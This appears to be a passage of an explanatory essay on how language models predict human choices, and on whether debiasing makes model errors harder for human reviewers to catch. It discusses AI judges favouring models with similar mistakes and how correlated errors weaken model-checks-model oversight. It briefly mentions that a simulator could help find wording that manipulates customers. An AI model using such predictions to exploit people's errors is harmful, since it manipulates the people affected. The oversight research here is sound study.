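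Reasoning made the predictions more rational without making them much more accurate. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but the average squared error also rose, from 0.114 to 0.163. The models gave the same prediction every time they reasoned about a problem, as if everybody would choose the same gamble. Asking what proportion of people would choose each option produced similar results. GPT-4o could predict some departures from the rule, though. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

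A test on somewhat newer models used the beauty contest, a guessing game from economics. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and in the usual version the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice would be about 33. If everyone worked that out and chose 33, the best choice would be 22, and perfectly logical players who expect the same of each other end up at 0. Real players usually stop after a step or two of this reasoning. If their average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who chose 0 loses.

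In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. The models' strategies were too clever to win because they assumed too much logic from their opponents, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. This happened whether the prompt described the opponents as first-year students or experienced scientists. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones, which reason at much greater length.

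### Right on average, wrong in the details

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. In one, people decide how much stock to order before they know the demand, and they typically order too little of a very profitable product and too much of a barely profitable one. The models mostly reproduced the direction of such effects, but the spread of their answers often differed from people's.

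Whether the lack of variation matters depends on the question. Suppose shop managers order between 20 and 60 boxes and average 40, while every simulated manager orders exactly 40. The simulation gives the right average, but a supplier who relies on it can't tell how often a shop will want 60. Changing the settings that control randomness in the models' output improved the spread fairly consistently. Asking the models to reason first improved it in some experiments and made it worse in others.

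Newer models also reproduce human choices without matching the way people are thought to reach them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, described as either a treat or a practical necessity. Every model chose the premium version more often when the product was described as a treat, as people do. According to the theory of human choice that the researchers tested, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes.

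A shop that used these models could therefore forecast sales accurately at today's prices but wrongly after a price rise. However, the comparison is with a theory and earlier findings about people, and no human participants answered the same questions. If the theory is wrong about people, the models may be more human-like than they appear.

### Misreading what a user wants

The assumption that people are rational also affects how a model interprets a user's past choices. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help with a budget, and their bank statement shows that they have paid for a gym membership all year. Half of such users still want the membership, and 95% of those who want it keep paying. If people were nearly rational, perhaps 5% of those who no longer wanted it would keep paying. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user wants the membership would be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. If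 60% of people with an unwanted membership never get round to cancelling, the probability is only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. The chatbot would leave the membership in the budget at 95%, but at 61% it should ask whether the user wants to keep it.

A model that assumes people always follow their plans can give bad advice. Saving whatever is left at the end of the month works for someone who always follows their plans, but many people would save more with an automatic transfer on payday. A model that predicts perfect follow-through has no reason to suggest the transfer.

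Such misreadings may be hard to notice because people make them too. In another experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues had models judge how strongly a choice showed that someone liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two other sweets together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with human observers' ranking. Psychologists have found that observers interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. A chatbot that makes the same assumption will therefore seem perceptive. It will be right whenever the user chose carefully, but wrong about the unused gym membership.

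Neither experiment measured whether real users get worse advice as a result, or whether debiasing adds to the problem. The researchers suspect that the assumption comes partly from training text, because editors remove many mistakes from books and articles before publication. If so, a model could predict too few human mistakes even if its developer never debiased it.

### Centaur and training on human choices

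Post-training can also improve a model's predictions of people, if it trains for that. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers used a form of LoRA, and the added weights amounted to 0.15% of the model. They trained Centaur only to predict what participants did, which took about five days on a single graphics processor.

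On participants it had not seen, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for each task. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems from a law school admission test better than Llama did, although its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning. When the researchers later tested it on the Psych-201 tasks that were new to it, the average gain was d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice the loss from reasoning training, but a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.08 to 0.48.

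This is strong evidence that further training doesn't have to cause the loss. The effect depends on the training target, which is a correct or popular answer for most chatbots but was the answer people actually gave for Centaur. The experiment doesn't show that one model can both predict human errors and avoid them. Centaur kept its performance on standard ability benchmarks, but it also became more like people on behavioural tests, which is not what a user wants from a financial adviser.

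Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did. When they removed everything except the sequence of responses, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four tasks. They conclude that it relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

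The false instruction is a questionable test of a predictor. The participants never received it, and the transcript showed them choosing other letters, so ignoring it would help a model predict the next response correctly. The test with only the responses is more worrying, because a model that relies on patterns in the sequence of responses may predict the next key press well but fail when someone changes the task, which is when a planner would want a forecast. But Centaur predicted less accurately in all the altered conditions, so it was making some use of the instructions and the description of the task.

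Researchers also disagree about what Centaur explains. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether its predictive success reveals anything about how the mind works. A health service that wants to know how patients will read a leaflet mostly doesn't need to resolve this question, as long as the predictions are also accurate for new leaflets.

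### Personas don't replace training

A simpler approach is to describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as they would. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201 by putting a short interview before each transcript. The interview covered the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. It had practically no effect on predictions of individual responses, with d between −0.02 and 0.02. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

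One reason may be that the transcript already contains more information about a person than the interview does. Adding someone's age to a record of 50 of their risky choices does little to improve a model's predictions. Personas might be more useful when the model has no earlier responses from the person, and other studies have found that they can make simulated groups resemble real ones. But they don't undo the effect of post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart told models to play as a naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional person, and the base models still outperformed post-trained ones in at least 94% of the comparisons for each persona.

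### Separate modes for advising and simulating

Liu, Geng and colleagues propose training separate models, one to meet people's expectations of good reasoning and another to behave as people do. This is probably the best way for a developer who wants to remove biases to avoid the trade-off. Training can then reduce anchoring and framing effects as far as possible in the model that gives advice, without removing them from the one that simulates people.

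The adviser and the simulator needn't be separate products. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer could store one large model with two small sets of added weights and load whichever the task requires. The adviser could also use the simulator's predictions. A health service might use the adviser to get the correct risk of a treatment and two clear ways to state it, then use the simulator to estimate how many patients would misunderstand each version. Centaur shows that the simulator's set of added weights can be small and take fairly little compute to train, but the combined system still needs testing.

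Researchers who only need predictions can sometimes use a base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart recommend base models for interactions with several rounds and post-trained models for single decisions. However, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer the public the base versions of their leading chatbots, so this option is mainly limited to open models. Base models also need structured prompts. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a partly filled-in answer for the model to complete. When they used a simpler, unstructured ending instead, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to under 10%.

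A good simulator also helps people who want to exploit other people's errors. A shop could use one to find the wording that makes customers overspend. Collins and colleagues warn that models that predict what people find engaging could help design addictive games. A developer might therefore restrict access to the simulator more tightly than access to the adviser.

The system also has to recognise whether a request calls for advice or for a simulation of how people would answer. "Would you take the sure $450 or the gamble?" could come from an economist running a simulated experiment or from a user making a real decision. A user who gets a simulated answer may lose money, which is worse than the misleading data point that results from giving the economist advice. The system should therefore treat unclear requests as requests for advice, and simulate people only when asked.

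## Whether people catch unfamiliar errors less often

An adviser with most of its biases trained out will still be wrong sometimes, and the last safeguard is often a person who reads its answer before acting on it. An accountant checking a chatbot's budget may know to look for figures that follow last year's too closely. Once training has removed that error, the accountant may not know what to look for. The worry that debiasing makes a model harder to check has four premises:

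1. Debiasing removes errors that people know.
2. Some errors remain.
3. The remaining errors look less familiar.
4. Reviewers therefore miss more of them.

The first premise holds for some narrow biases, such as overreaction in one-step forecasts. Nobody seriously disputes the second, and the evidence on the third is mixed. On the fourth, no study appears to have measured how often people catch a model's errors before and after debiasing.

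An error can be familiar in two ways. A statistics teacher recognises the conjunction fallacy from having seen it many times. Someone who has never heard of it may find the wrong answer to the Linda problem familiar because they would give it themselves, so they will approve it. Debiasing a model removes the errors that the teacher would catch most easily, but it also removes errors that the untrained person would miss.

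### Measuring how far errors overlap

Error consistency measures whether two decision-makers fail on the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a standard measure of agreement between raters:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The raw agreement is high mainly because both are usually right.

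The table shows how 100 questions could divide between them, with each always getting 80 right.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only one right | Neither right | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |
| As expected by chance | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Partial | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Complete | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on people and image-recognition networks, and found that the networks' errors were much more like each other's than like people's. The images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people, but was only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain.

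Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers the person and the model give. In the third row of the table, it is 0.375 whether their answers to the ten questions they both get wrong all match or all differ. The distinction matters for a reviewer who works out an answer before reading the model's, because identical wrong answers hide a problem that different ones would reveal. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that counts agreement on the answer itself and can use the probabilities a model gives to each option. If the questions have four options and both parties simply pick one, CAPA for the third row is 0.42 when their wrong answers to those ten questions all match and 0.13 when they all differ.

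### Whether better models make stranger errors

In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that most of the wrong answers given by the models they tested were unlike people's. Several later studies found more resemblance. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 exam questions with data on how many students had picked each option. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between about half and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. Large models did so at least as often as small ones.

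*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, across 38 models, those users rated more highly tended more towards the errors that a theory of human reasoning predicts. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday reasoning problems in which changing one word made both people and models fail. For example, both could complete "The soup gets ..." when the answer was "warmer", but did badly when the soup was on the table and the answer was "colder".

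The most detailed comparison of human and model errors is *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). It used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a program for the correct rule until it produced that answer, which gave a guess at the rule the solver had used. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Using the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error in people and in every model tested.

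People's success rates on each puzzle correlated only weakly with models' (0.30–0.34), while models' success rates correlated more strongly with one another (0.49–0.82). But human and model errors were harder to tell apart when the models were more accurate. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, a simple classifier correctly identified which was which 68–77% of the time for models less accurate than people. For models more accurate than people, it was correct 57–63% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

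This counts against the third premise, but the better models made fewer errors, which makes a difference harder to detect. The method also reconstructed only about half to two-thirds of the wrong answers, and the strangest errors may be among the rest.

These studies also compare weaker models with stronger ones, rather than one model before and after debiasing. Training that removes only human-like errors will raise the share of errors that aren't human-like, even if it creates no new ones. The poorer fit to human behaviour after post-training suggests that models' answers can become less human-like, but it isn't evidence of how their remaining errors look to a reviewer.

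### How unlike errors can help

If a person and a model are each wrong in 20% of cases, both are wrong in 20% of cases when their errors overlap completely, but in only 4% when their errors are independent. Removing the errors that models share with people could therefore make the two more useful to each other, even if the model's overall accuracy stayed the same.

The benefit of working as a team depends on how well the team can tell which member is right. If two members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and exactly one is right in 32%. A team that tosses a coin when only one is right will be right 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, no better than either member alone. A team that picks the right member in three out of four of those cases will be right 64% + 24% = 88% of the time.

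*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared the judgements of 145 people and five image-recognition networks on 4,800 distorted images. A statistical program combined the answers of pairs made up of two people, two networks or one of each, taking into account how confident each member was. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65–0.75 between two networks. Mixed pairs often did better than both kinds of matched pair, but only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, which they note conflicts with the aim of building models that think like people.

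Their program weighed answers that people and networks had given separately, whereas a reviewer usually reads the model's answer first and may simply accept it. Real teams have a weaker record. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a review in which only 30% of studies found that the team beat both the person and the AI. The paper proves that such a gain is impossible when their errors overlap too much, and conjectures that gains are rare because most pairs have too much overlap. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) offers some support. In its experiments on several tasks, AI assistance helped less in judging book reviews, where the AI's errors overlapped most with people's.

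*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) used 3,957 items from datasets on AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items, and groups of people working without assistance were right on another 12.7%. A perfect method for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0%, but none of the methods tested improved accuracy consistently. Raters who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors, possibly because the assistance drew them towards the model's mistakes. If so, independent errors would help only if reviewers formed their own view first.

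### Using one model to check another

A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer, but its errors may overlap more with the first model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

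Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models using CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models that made similar mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

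Majority voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In a test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

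Pooling works better when only one reviewer has to catch an error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. The seven errors that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

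People may be especially useful for finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how AI judges struggle to notice what is missing from clinical notes. It contrasts this with an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But they caught only about a quarter to a third of either kind, so human review was a weak safeguard even against ordinary mistakes.

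### What reviewers notice

The closest evidence on human-like errors comes from translation, and it suggests that people may correct these errors less often than unfamiliar ones. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated a 2014 experiment in which students corrected a machine translation, using the same source text but a newer neural system. The new students corrected a smaller share of the errors, although they found the work about as demanding. Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they were more like a person's. The comparison can't confirm this, because the students were different and a better system may leave mainly the difficult errors.

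The older system's errors may also have been easier to see because they made the text ungrammatical, which a chatbot's errors rarely do. A chatbot can ignore a relevant measurement and still explain its answer in ordinary prose, so an unfamiliar kind of error may not look odd to a reader.

Other experiments measure what people think of errors they have already seen. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it to earn 50 cents. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents. People don't usually fail at easy tasks, but the difference in bids was not reliable, so these unfamiliar failures did not clearly make participants rely on the tool less. Seeing five errors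 instead of one lowered the average bid more, from 27 cents to 21. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's failures, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found the errors themselves. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) has the same limitation, because every mistake its participants rated was easy to see.

Warnings can make people somewhat more attentive to AI errors. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who were warned about AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. These figures are self-reported and don't show which errors people caught.

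### An experiment that would test the worry

In this invented example, a model makes 120 familiar errors and 80 unfamiliar ones in 1,000 answers. Reviewers catch half of the familiar errors and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, in line with the worry that people catch unfamiliar errors less often. Debiasing then removes 100 of the familiar errors. The table shows two possible results.

| | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
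|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 120 | 80 | 42% | 116 |
| After, with no new errors | 20 | 80 | 34% | 66 |
| After, with 80 new unfamiliar errors | 20 | 160 | 32% | 122 |

In the second row, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, as the four premises predict, but they also miss far fewer errors. Even if they stopped checking, they would miss 100 errors, fewer than before. In this example, debiasing increases the number of missed errors only if it adds more than about 71 unfamiliar errors while removing 100 familiar ones. Overcorrection could do that, for instance by teaching a model to ignore useful numbers along with random ones. The number of errors missed is therefore a better measure than the share caught, ideally with more harmful errors given more weight.

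Researchers could test whether people catch unfamiliar errors less often by using three versions of a model: the original, a debiased one and a control trained for just as long on ordinary prompts. Each would answer the same questions, and experts would mark the errors. A separate group of people would answer the questions without help, and an error would count as familiar if many of them made it. Reviewers would then judge a random mixture of the models' right and wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every answer would catch every error.

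A second part would isolate the effect of familiarity. The researchers would plant either a common human error or an unusual one in otherwise identical answers, matching the two errors for their effect on the final figure and the harm they would do. Distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 40% one would take about 385 verdicts on each kind of error, and considerably more if each reviewer gave several.

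Some reviewers should know about cognitive biases and others should not, since the two groups may find different errors easy to catch. Half of each group could write down their own answer before seeing the model's, to test whether this keeps them from following the model. The experiment should also include a second session after reviewers have learned which errors they missed. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are very unlike people, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. If reviewers caught many more of the unusual errors in the second session, a developer could reduce the problem by showing reviewers examples of the debiased model's typical mistakes.
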